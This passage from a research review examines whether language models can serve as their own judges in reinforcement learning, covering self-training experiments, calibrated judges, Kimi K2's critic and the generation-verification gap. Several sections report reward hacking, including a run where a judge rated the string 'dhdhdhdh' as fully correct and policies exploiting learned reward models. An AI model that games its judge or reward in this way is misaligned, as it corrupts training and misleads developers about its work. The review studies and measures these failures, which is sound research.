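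Training raised the large judge's accuracy by almost 11 points and the small judge's by almost nothing. The small model did not learn to judge its own answers better, and its policy did not improve. The best result needed a judge about 19 times the size of the policy, trained on labels from a still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the policy, which is impossible when a model judges itself.

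A supporter of self-evaluation could reply that future models will be more like the 32-billion-parameter judge than the small one. But that judge was assessing a much weaker model's work. In the same experiments, answers from Qwen3-8B were harder to judge than answers from Qwen3-1.7B. If a more capable model judged its own work, its judging would need to improve faster than its answers became harder to judge.

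### Work that tests do not reach

Part of the case for model judges is that mechanical checks fail more often than is commonly assumed. Rule-based checkers have particular trouble with equations and matrices written in unfamiliar notation. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a widely used checker, Math-Verify, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether an answer matched the reference. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them.

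Such errors can waste most of a training run. When Whitehouse and colleagues used Math-Verify to score the hard-to-check problems, the policy reached 35.7%, barely above its starting point. On problems that Math-Verify could handle, it reached 39.6%. It did better with the trained 32-billion-parameter judge, reaching 43.4%, even though that judge had no reference answers.

This is a real success for model judges, but the check they beat was faulty. Known answers also still helped when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own work. The policy reached 40.7% when the judge could see the reference answers, compared with 38.8% when it couldn't.

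Open-ended requests have no reference answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 requests from a collection of real conversations, using the same model to compare its answers in pairs. Its win rate rose from 39.2% to 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 6.9% to 14.7% on a creative-writing benchmark. It did better on both than a policy trained with one of the highest-ranked public reward models. Correcting for answer length reduces the AlpacaEval gain from 10 points to 6.4, so the policy won some of those comparisons by writing more. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these tests, so the results show that other model judges also preferred the new answers, but not whether people would have.

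METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR's finding does not show which training signal caused the progress. Developers may have used model judges, skills learned from pass/fail rewards in mathematics and coding may have carried over to other work, or the models may have benefited from better pre-training.

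Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task is close to what self-evaluation would require on open-ended work, because the model has to judge the quality of reasoning that no program can check.

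## The case that outside tests stay necessary

A sceptic can accept that models will get better at judging and still expect outside tests to remain necessary, for three separate reasons. A model that judges its own answers gets no new facts about the world. If a false belief caused an error, the same belief can keep the model from noticing the error when it checks. Training also rewards any wrong answer that the judge accepts, so the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes, even if the judge comes from another developer and shares none of that model's beliefs.

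### Self-judging supplies no new facts

Suppose the shop that wants the sales program is British and writes 3 April as 03/04. The request doesn't include this detail, and most of the policy's programs read the month first. The policy can judge all of its programs and train on the ones it rates highest, but it can't determine the shop's date format from the request or its own parameters. Running the programs on the shop's records would reveal the format, because a program that reads the month first fails on a date such as 25/12.

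Selecting answers changes only their proportions. If the policy writes an answer with probability P and the judge accepts that answer with probability a, then

share among accepted answers = P × a ÷ overall acceptance rate

If the judge accepts half of all answers, an answer that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge always accepts makes up 2% of the accepted answers. An answer that the policy never writes stays at zero. Training on unit tests also works by reweighting what the policy writes, but a test result depends on the shop's records, whereas a self-judge's verdict depends only on the request, the policy's parameters and chance.

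*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can improve using only its own verdicts. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which ones lie. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding characters makes a puzzle harder. The models trained on puzzles with two or three characters and were then tested on puzzles with two to eight.

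For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. The researchers discarded solutions on which the verdicts were too divided and trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a second version, the model also revised its rejected solutions and learned from the cases where it then accepted the revision. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with an answer key in place of the verdicts.

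| Model (billions of parameters) | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Once it could revise its solutions, the largest model scored only 0.8 points below the answer-key version. That gap is within the variation between test runs, although the answer-key version did no revising and might have gained from it. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The four-billion-parameter Gemma model got 62% of the answer-key gain from its own verdicts, while the larger Qwen model got only 16%. We can learn little from the smallest Gemma model's result, because random guessing would score about 7% on these puzzles.

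The "own verdicts" figures for Gemma also make self-judging look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best of four thresholds for accepting a solution, and choosing the best one requires an answer key. With the other three thresholds, training made the smallest model worse.

To see what self-training had changed, the researchers gave the four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem. Three rounds of self-training raised its single-attempt score on the puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly made the model more likely to give solutions it could already reach.

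The puzzles alone are weak evidence for this, since 32 random guesses would solve about 60% of them. But the pattern was the same on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems on which guessing rarely works. The single-attempt score rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the 32-attempt score barely changed, from 93.8% to 94.0%. The researchers don't give 32-attempt scores for models trained with the answer key, so those scores might have stayed just as flat.

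The answer key raised the model's score on single attempts. The model trained first on puzzles with two or three characters, then on puzzles with four or five. It reached 44.8% when it used its own verdicts for both steps and 53.3% when it had the answer key for the second step only. Its score was no higher when it had the key for both steps. Its own verdicts could therefore replace the key on the easier puzzles, but not on the harder ones.

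### A false belief can hide the error it causes

If a policy writes a program that reads 03/04 as 4 March, it will probably read the date the same way when it checks the program. The check would then pass the program because both rely on the assumption that the month comes first.

The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and its checker accepts 95% of the right answers. Accuracy then depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers the checker catches.

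| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 240 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 92% | 73% |

If shared beliefs cut the share of wrong answers the checker catches from 80% to 20%, the answers it accepts are only three percentage points more accurate than the full set. A developer without an answer key wouldn't see this. The model would look better with the weaker checker, which accepts 90.5% of its answers, than with the stronger one, which accepts 72.5%.

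Repeating the check helps only with errors the checker missed by chance. If each check independently catches 80% of errors, requiring an answer to pass twice leaves 12 wrong answers, and about 98% of accepted answers are right. But if the 240 wrong answers in the second column all come from beliefs the checker shares, they pass the second check too. The second check also rejects a few more right answers, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 72%.

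Real checkers can be as weak as the one in the second column. Qi and colleagues gave the four-billion-parameter Gemma model 50 right and 50 wrong puzzle solutions to judge. Before self-training, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so the factor 1 − f − n was only 0.10. At those rates, if a model's answers are right 70% of the time, about 74% of the accepted answers would be right. After one round of self-training, it accepted 31 of the right solutions and 9 of the wrong ones, which raises the factor to 0.44 and the share of accepted answers that are right to 89%. The model improved considerably without any outside labels, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. Much of what made it miss errors at first was not a fixed belief.

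A checker may miss an error because it did not check thoroughly or is poor at the task, as the Gemma model may have been at first, rather than because it shares the belief behind the error. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that checking helps less when two models' answers are more alike, which is better evidence for shared beliefs. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, raises the same worry about oversight, since a judge built on the same base model as its subject may have the same blind spots. Garg found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family, but a judge without that favouritism could still miss the same factual mistakes as its subject.

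### Training searches for the judge's mistakes

A developer can measure a judge's accuracy on a sample of answers before training, but training produces far more answers than any such sample contains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the judge score it too highly, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing the phrase. In a run as long as DeepSeek's, the phrase would appear more than 500 times even if training did nothing to encourage it. Each time the phrase gets an undeserved high reward, training makes the model more likely to use it again.

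A rare trick doesn't always spread. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, triggers that were rare and tended to occur in wrong answers usually faded. But the developer can't rely on a trick fading without knowing which tricks exist.

DeepSeek used rules instead of learned reward models to score reasoning tasks, partly because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the reward model to keep up would have needed much more computing and a more complicated training process. DeepSeek avoided both reward models that score each step of the reasoning and those that score only the result.

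For general requests, the company took precautions with its helpfulness reward model. It compared each pair of training answers four times, randomising their order, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. Even so, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

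Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, made a more general version of the argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Explaining why developers struggle to reward partial solutions, Karpathy said that a judge with billions of parameters will almost certainly give high scores to some nonsensical inputs, and that reinforcement learning will find them. He described a training run in which the reward for solving mathematics problems suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as fully correct. The judge's own training had not included such text, so the judge had not learned to give it a low score.

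The developer could add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy objected that the retrained judge would have other weaknesses, since "there's an infinity of adversarial examples". He conceded that they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds of retraining, but was unsure how far that would go.

This is an expert's recollection of one run, without figures for how often such failures happen. Karpathy's estimate that a judge might hold up for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100, also looks too pessimistic as a general rule, since DeepSeek used preference rewards for 400 steps. Both accounts are more than a year old and concern weaker judges than those available now. A better judge would make exploitable mistakes rarer, but the argument still holds as long as some remain and training runs long enough for the model to find them.

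An outside test can also make exploitable mistakes, such as passing code with a bug that no test case triggers. The advantage of unit tests is that these mistakes come from missing cases, and a developer can add a case without changing the results of the others. Retraining a judge to reject one string, by contrast, may change its scores on many other inputs.

### Longer runs without an outside signal

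If these arguments are right, self-training should often begin well and then stall or go wrong. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that self-training systems often degenerate because they have no external criterion for judging the quality of their data. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that a model trained on its own rewards at first performed about as well as models trained on correct answers, but later declined. Its rewards were initially related to correctness, but they could come to reflect the model's confidence instead, so that a confidently held false belief would receive a high reward.

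When a model also writes its own practice questions, some of them may be invalid. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that invalid questions became more common with each round of self-training. Filtering questions by how consistent the model's answers were increased the share of invalid questions in the training data. Consistency is a reasonable sign of a correct answer when the question is valid, but a model can also give the same answer repeatedly to a question that has no correct answer. The researchers' remedy is partly a better self-check, in which the model first learns to recognise and reject invalid questions and its judgments are then used to filter the training data.

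Zhong had a small model set its own rewards, an extreme case of training without an outside signal. Each of the 60 runs trained Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on 2,400 questions. In half of the runs, the follow-up message told the model that it was in training and could use its score to shape itself. In the other half, the message only asked for a grade. The model's grading reply was rewarded only for giving a valid number, so generous grading earned no direct reward. However, training did make answers more likely if they led the model to give a high number.

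Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, different versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". The original model also always denied having feelings. The trained models' claims to have feelings are hard to interpret because many of those models answered yes to almost any question.

Runs with the same follow-up message differed only by chance, and the starting scores may help explain why chance mattered so much. When asked to grade its own answers, the untrained model gave a number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. With so many scores at the top of the scale, they did little to separate good answers from bad, and GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. Zhong did not test most of the design choices separately, so self-scoring may not be the main cause of the drift.

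### What checking can still add

The first argument is strongest for facts about the world, such as a shop's date format. It is weaker for reasoning, where the question may already contain everything needed to answer it. A model that gets a Knights and Knaves puzzle wrong, for example, has failed to work out the consequences of what it read, and checking can reveal them. Qi and colleagues found that in 100 attempts by the four-billion-parameter Gemma model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right solutions from 59 to 74. The smallest model's revisions, however, spoiled nearly as many solutions as they corrected.

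Changing a model's instructions can also help it detect errors it had missed. Gemma 3 27B classified puzzle solutions correctly 68% of the time with instructions written specifically for the puzzles, and 90% of the time with a more general set. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so it must already have been able to detect many of the errors it missed with the first set. Still, the researchers needed another model with access to the solutions to tell which instructions worked better.

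Improving single attempts still matters when the 32-attempt score stays flat. A user who asks for one sales program benefits if the policy writes a working version on the first try more often, even if it would otherwise have written one after more tries.

A checker can also get new facts by running code or reading sources. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, include such systems in their definition of self-improvement, which requires only that the process run without continuing human supervision. Qi and colleagues describe one example, Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming tasks and attempts them. A separate program then checks both the tasks and the answers by running code. The model needs no human-written questions or answer key, but its rewards depend on what happens when the code runs.

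This reply answers the first argument by giving up the claim that outside tests are unnecessary. If the policy runs its sales program on the shop's records and the program crashes at 25/12, the policy has used an outside test, even though nobody told it to. Reading the shop's bookkeeping manual is a less clear case. The manual could supply the date format the policy lacked, but the policy would still have to find the right page, understand it and notice that it contradicts the program. A false belief could interfere at any of those steps, whereas the crash would happen whatever the policy believed.

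## The case for judges anchored to outside checks

When a sales program crashes on 25/12, the crash also exposes a mistake by any judge that approved the program. If the developer uses such results to correct the judge, one test run can make the judge's scores more accurate for many programs that never get run. The middle view in the debate is that a model can score most outputs as long as outside results keep correcting it. The developer then uses the outside test to train and audit the judge rather than to grade every answer.

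On this view, a judge could also score work that has no test, such as the two-page report for the shop's owner. But this works only if correcting the judge on programs also makes it better at judging prose.

### How Kimi K2 corrected its own critic

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI built for a model with about a trillion parameters. Where a check existed, Moonshot gave K2 pass/fail rewards, using known answers to score its work in mathematics, science and logic puzzles, and unit tests to score its code. It kept only problems of moderate difficulty, because a model learns little from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. This part of the training also used some model judges. One decided whether answers met instructions too subtle for a program to check, and a further check looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed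 an instruction.

K2 ranked its own answers to creative writing requests and open-ended questions. Moonshot first taught it to judge during supervised fine-tuning, using datasets of preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each request, then acted as the critic and compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some criteria expressed general values for the assistant, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and others were written by people for particular kinds of request. Moonshot could make a criterion mandatory, but otherwise K2 could weigh the criteria against its own preferences.

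A third process, which ran throughout reinforcement learning, anchored the critic to outside checks. Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to problems that had checkable results. If the critic prefers a solution with a wrong final answer to one with the right answer, checking the answer key reveals the mistake, and an update can make the critic less likely to repeat it. Because the answers come from the current version of K2, the critic can also learn from new kinds of error as they appear, which a frozen judge cannot do.

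According to Moonshot, this process "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data" and led to improvements in areas such as creative writing. But the account of the method in *Kimi K2* includes no comparison with a critic that did not receive the updates. In July 2025 the finished model ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between answers. That ranking reflects everything that went into K2, including its pre-training, so it can't show what the critic's updates contributed.

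### What developers described in 2026

DeepSeek has moved closer to self-judging. It used a separate reward model to score helpfulness for DeepSeek-R1, but in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the company reports dropping such models. On tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained now judges answers against rubrics, and it learns both to judge and to write through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check.

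DeepSeek says the new judge needs only a small set of human annotations, because the model can generalise from them with its own reasoning. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" but, in describing the judge, gives no figures for this and doesn't mention using results from mathematics or code to correct judgments of other work.

Another change may make such a correction harder. DeepSeek dropped the stage that mixed different kinds of reward. In its place, a single model learns from several specialists, each trained in its own domain. If the writing specialist sees no mathematics problems during reinforcement learning, an answer key can't correct its judging at that stage.

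Moonshot released a larger successor to K2, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), in July 2026. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that K3's judge writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. If this is a knockout tournament, eight answers need seven comparisons, against 28 for every possible pair. The paper's description doesn't cover whether checkable results still update the judge, so it is unclear whether Moonshot kept the most distinctive part of K2's design.

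### Calibration as a second anchor

Moonshot's updates were meant to change which answers the critic preferred. A developer can also use outside results to correct how confident a judge's scores are. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct, about 30% of those it scores 0.3 are correct, and so on. If only 60% of the sales programs scored 0.8 work when the developer runs them, the judge is overconfident and those scores need lowering. The developer can run a sample of the programs instead of all of them, but small samples are imprecise. If a calibrated judge scored 100 programs 0.8, usually between 72 and 88 of them would work.

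A calibrated judge can still be useless for training. If a policy is right 72% of the time, a judge that scores every answer 0.72 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy can't learn from identical scores. A good judge also has to score right answers above wrong ones.

Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, tested a calibrated judge as the source of rewards. Their judge has about 26 billion parameters and was adapted from a Qwen model to choose between listed options. It reads a problem and an answer, then gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key or writing out any reasoning. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because models can favour an option for its position. They then adjusted the probability p with a standard formula:

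reward = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to mathematics problems, and got a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.50 becomes 0.36. The researchers kept a and b fixed throughout training.

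The training algorithm was a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so larger differences in score produce larger advantages. Suppose the judge gives seven wrong answers 0.05 and an eighth wrong answer 0.13. The eighth gets an advantage of about +0.07. If the eighth answer is instead right and scores 0.90, its advantage is about +0.74. Ordinary GRPO would give it about +2.65 in both cases and lose the information in the judge's confidence.

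The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which trained for 100 steps on mathematics problems. Only the source of the reward differed between runs.

| Source of reward | Score on MATH500 | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same Qwen model | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Calibrated Decision Rewards | 76.8% | 88.4% |
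| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% |

The policy trained with the judge did about as well as the one trained with the answer key, even though the judge saw no answers to the training problems. Random rewards produced almost no gain. They are a useful control because Qwen models have improved in some earlier experiments even when the rewards carried no information.

The experiment gives less support to calibration itself. The ordinary judge got the same adjustment, with its own fitted values of a and b, so no run tested an unadjusted judge. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges is also within the noise, with only one run for each. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, so the result is weak evidence about how well a model can judge its own work.

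### Whether calibration held as the policy changed

A judge calibrated before training may stop being calibrated once the policy learns to write differently. Agnihotri and Kapoor could check for this because they compared all 25,600 answers in each run with the answer key, without using the results as rewards. They grouped the answers by score and measured the average gap between the judge's scores and the share of answers that were right. This calibration error was 0.074 (about seven percentage points) for their judge and 0.141 for the ordinary judge.

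The judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. The rewards didn't rise faster than accuracy, as they should have if the policy had been learning to fool the judge. This is good evidence that the judge held up during a short run in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 100 times as many steps, and a run that long would give a policy far more chances to find a weakness.

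The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. The researchers trained another copy of the policy on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. With a cut-off of 50%, it passed 65% of the right answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, about four in ten of those it passed were wrong.

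In this run, the reward also gave partial credit for the share of steps before the first error. For example, an answer with a 0.2 probability of being correct and its first error halfway through would score 0.4. Right answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. The signal was weaker because this gap is much narrower than with the answer key, which gives right answers 1 and wrong ones 0.

The policy still improved from 72.2% to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when it was trained with the answer key. When the researchers used the key for right answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones, the policy reached 75.7%. The differences between these three trained policies are within the noise. Combining the key and the judge still makes sense, since only the judge can give partial credit.

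### Auditing a judge during training

Outside results can also reveal when a judge has stopped working, even if they aren't used to train it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an audit in which an answer checker marks the policy's final answers while a frozen judge supplies the rewards. The researchers track the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the checker's, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. They treat a fall in this correlation during training as reward hacking. Accuracy can hide this, because if 95% of a policy's answers are right, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

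Repeated audits partly address the sceptic's worry that some tricks are too rare to show up in a sample taken before training. If training spreads such a trick to 5% of answers, a fresh sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one example, though the outside check still has to recognise that the answer is bad.

For work without a pass/fail test, developers often audit one judge with another. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a rubric derived from experts' judgments as part of the reward for a system that retrieves material and answers questions. The rubric score was bound to rise in training, so the researchers had two other judges rate the answers without seeing the rubric. Those judges had reference answers, so the audit was stronger than one judge's opinion of another, but reference answers wouldn't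 be available for most writing or advice.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a weaker audit for programming agents, which write and fix code over many steps. It supplemented pass/fail rewards with the policy's own comparisons of its attempts, which could, for instance, favor the more efficient of two correct attempts. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of these judgments with those of Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model. Agreement was generally around 0.6–0.7, where guessing between two equally common options would give about 0.5. It fell somewhat late in training, though the policy's programming kept improving. An audit by another model can't show whether the policy's judgments were getting worse or starting to reflect differences that K2.5 missed.

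### From mathematics and code to writing and advice

The middle view depends most on transfer, meaning that correcting a judge on checkable work improves its judgments of work that has no check. Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest to testing this. They applied the adjustment fitted on mathematics, unchanged, to the judge's scores in four other areas.

| Kind of answer | Calibration error before adjustment | After the mathematics adjustment | Share correct among raw scores above 0.9 |
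|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.048 | 87% |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% |
| Following precise instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% |

The adjustment helped in all four new areas, though only slightly for code. Agnihotri and Kapoor say the judge was overconfident about code because it didn't run the programs. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labelled programs reduced the error for code to 0.090. The mathematics adjustment made the ordinary judge's calibration worse in all four areas, so even this limited kind of transfer depends on the judge.

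All of these areas have answers that a key or a program can check. The adjustment also just rescales the judge's scores, so it can't help the judge detect a fault it had missed. Moonshot makes a much larger claim, that training a critic on checkable problems improves its judgment of creative writing. A direct test would be to train two copies of a critic, only one of them with corrections from mathematics and code, and compare their verdicts on essays or advice with those of experienced readers. Neither Moonshot's account of K2's critic nor Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments include such a test.

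There are reasons to expect some transfer from checkable work to other kinds of judgment. A critic that learns from mathematics to look for steps that don't follow might also notice a contradiction in the two-page report. Code results could teach it to doubt claims about what a program does, several of which appear in the report. But a mathematics answer key contains no information about whether a shopkeeper will find a paragraph clear, or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, despite their rapid progress in coding. This suggests that skill at checkable work doesn't carry over automatically, though it doesn't show whether the models would have judged even worse without training on such work.

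### Objections from both sides

A sceptic can object that the anchor is weakest where a developer most needs it. If a program can be tested, the developer can often just run the test, so the judge matters more for hard problems and open-ended work. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge became overconfident on hard problems, and evidence is lacking that corrections carry over to open-ended work.

Developers can collect human judgments for the uncheckable tasks themselves, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did with expert labels for mathematical proofs. This anchors the judge more directly than training it on mathematics and hoping the skill transfers, but it brings back some of the limits of human feedback. A judge calibrated to readers' preferences can predict that 80% of them will like a piece of advice, but the advice may still be bad.

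A supporter of self-evaluation can object that judges need the anchor only temporarily. Better judges already seem to need fewer labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, tested on several models' answers to problems with known solutions, gave better probabilities with no calibration labels than the ordinary judge did with 1,600. DeepSeek's move to a small set of annotations also suggests this, though the company doesn't say how small. If this continues, a developer might eventually correct a judge so rarely that the outside results hardly affect its scores.

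A judge that needs few corrections still needs to be audited. Agnihotri and Kapoor knew that their judge worked well without labels only because they had labels to compare it with. A judge that is reliable on one set of problems may also be unreliable on the next, as theirs was when it became overconfident on harder problems. They expect that about 100 labelled answers to hard problems would correct this, but they have not yet tested it.

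## Whether checking improves as models become more capable

A model can get better at judging a fixed set of answers without getting better at judging its own answers. As it becomes more capable, it takes on harder problems, and its remaining mistakes tend to be harder to spot. Its checking can therefore improve, but too slowly to keep up with these changes, which is easy to miss with a single measurement.

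### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Let J(W) be the average true score of the answers produced by a writer W, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A checker C judges each answer, and a rule turns its judgment into a weight, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Then

gap(W, C) = J(W's answers, weighted by C) − J(W)

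When the writer and the checker are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by filtering its own answers. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. It divides the gap on each question by the room for improvement, 1 − J(W), and averages the results over the questions.

Suppose a small model and a large one each write ten answers to the same question and then filter them with their own verdicts:

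| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before filtering | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right answers accepted | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 60% | 87.5% |
| Gap | 20 points | 7.5 points |
| Relative gap | 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33 | 7.5 ÷ 20 = 0.38 |

The large model has a smaller gap than the small model but a larger relative gap. It also fails to catch half of its wrong answers, compared with a third for the small model. The relative gap can therefore rise even when a model catches a smaller share of its own errors.

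### Growth with pre-training compute

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of base models, which have had only pre-training. The models wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, the relative gap grew with the amount of compute used in pre-training, provided that the model explained its reasoning before giving a score. The growth looked roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount to the relative gap. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and expect the slope to differ between families.

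The plain gap showed no such trend. In the Qwen-2 family, a correct-or-incorrect check raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.3 points and the 72-billion-parameter model's by 2.4 points. Some of the smallest models in the study gained nothing from almost any kind of checking.

On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one percentage point from checking, even though the largest answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking its answer adds little. Their other exception was small Sudoku puzzles. A finished grid is much easier to check than to produce, yet only the largest models benefited from checking. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's score from 9% to 26%, while the smaller models stayed near zero. The researchers suspect that most models had seen mathematical checking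 during pre-training but not Sudoku checking.

Self-training also didn't keep working for longer in larger models. When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size.

### Newer models check as they write

These base models date from 2024 or earlier. Lu and colleagues included later models trained to reason at length. They found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own finished answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more.

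Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the two older families. If a model corrects the mistakes it can detect as it writes, most of those left are ones it can't detect, so a second check finds little. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by stopping the models from checking while they wrote.

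The apparent conflict with Song and colleagues comes partly from the choice of measure. Lu and colleagues report the gain in percentage points, and that gain didn't grow with compute in the earlier study either. But the choice of measure can't explain why, after reasoning training, Qwen models became more likely to pass their own wrong answers even as they became more useful for checking other families' work. Their general ability to check had improved, but it helped less with their own answers.

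### Recalling a fact and recognising it

More recent work complicates the finding that models gain nothing from checking facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and taught them to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. With enough training, most of them could do both equally well. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, but the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

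On this account, Song and colleagues found no gap because their trivia questions covered facts that the models had either learned thoroughly or hardly seen. The tasks also differed, since Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the statements. A model may reject someone else's false statement more easily than one it has just produced and may treat as true.

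Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They created false statements by altering the true figures, for instance changing a price by up to 2%.

| Model | States the fact correctly | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
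| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Every model was asked about the same facts, so the table shows that larger models check more accurately in absolute terms. The factor 1 − f − n, which measures how much of the true reward is left after a judge's errors, rises from 0.34 for the smallest Gemini model to 0.65 for the largest. Recall of the facts improved even faster, so the gap between recognising and stating them shrank.

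Giving the models more time to reason did not help much. A higher reasoning setting mainly made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. It accepted 90% of true statements instead of 82%, but rejected 61% of false ones instead of 64%.

The models had trouble rejecting outdated answers. After the researchers taught the open models a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but also accepted the old one as correct. A policy that judges its own work could therefore reward an answer that is no longer true. The commercial models showed a weaker version of this problem with weekly music charts. They were more likely to reject a song picked at random from the top ten than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later.

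### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

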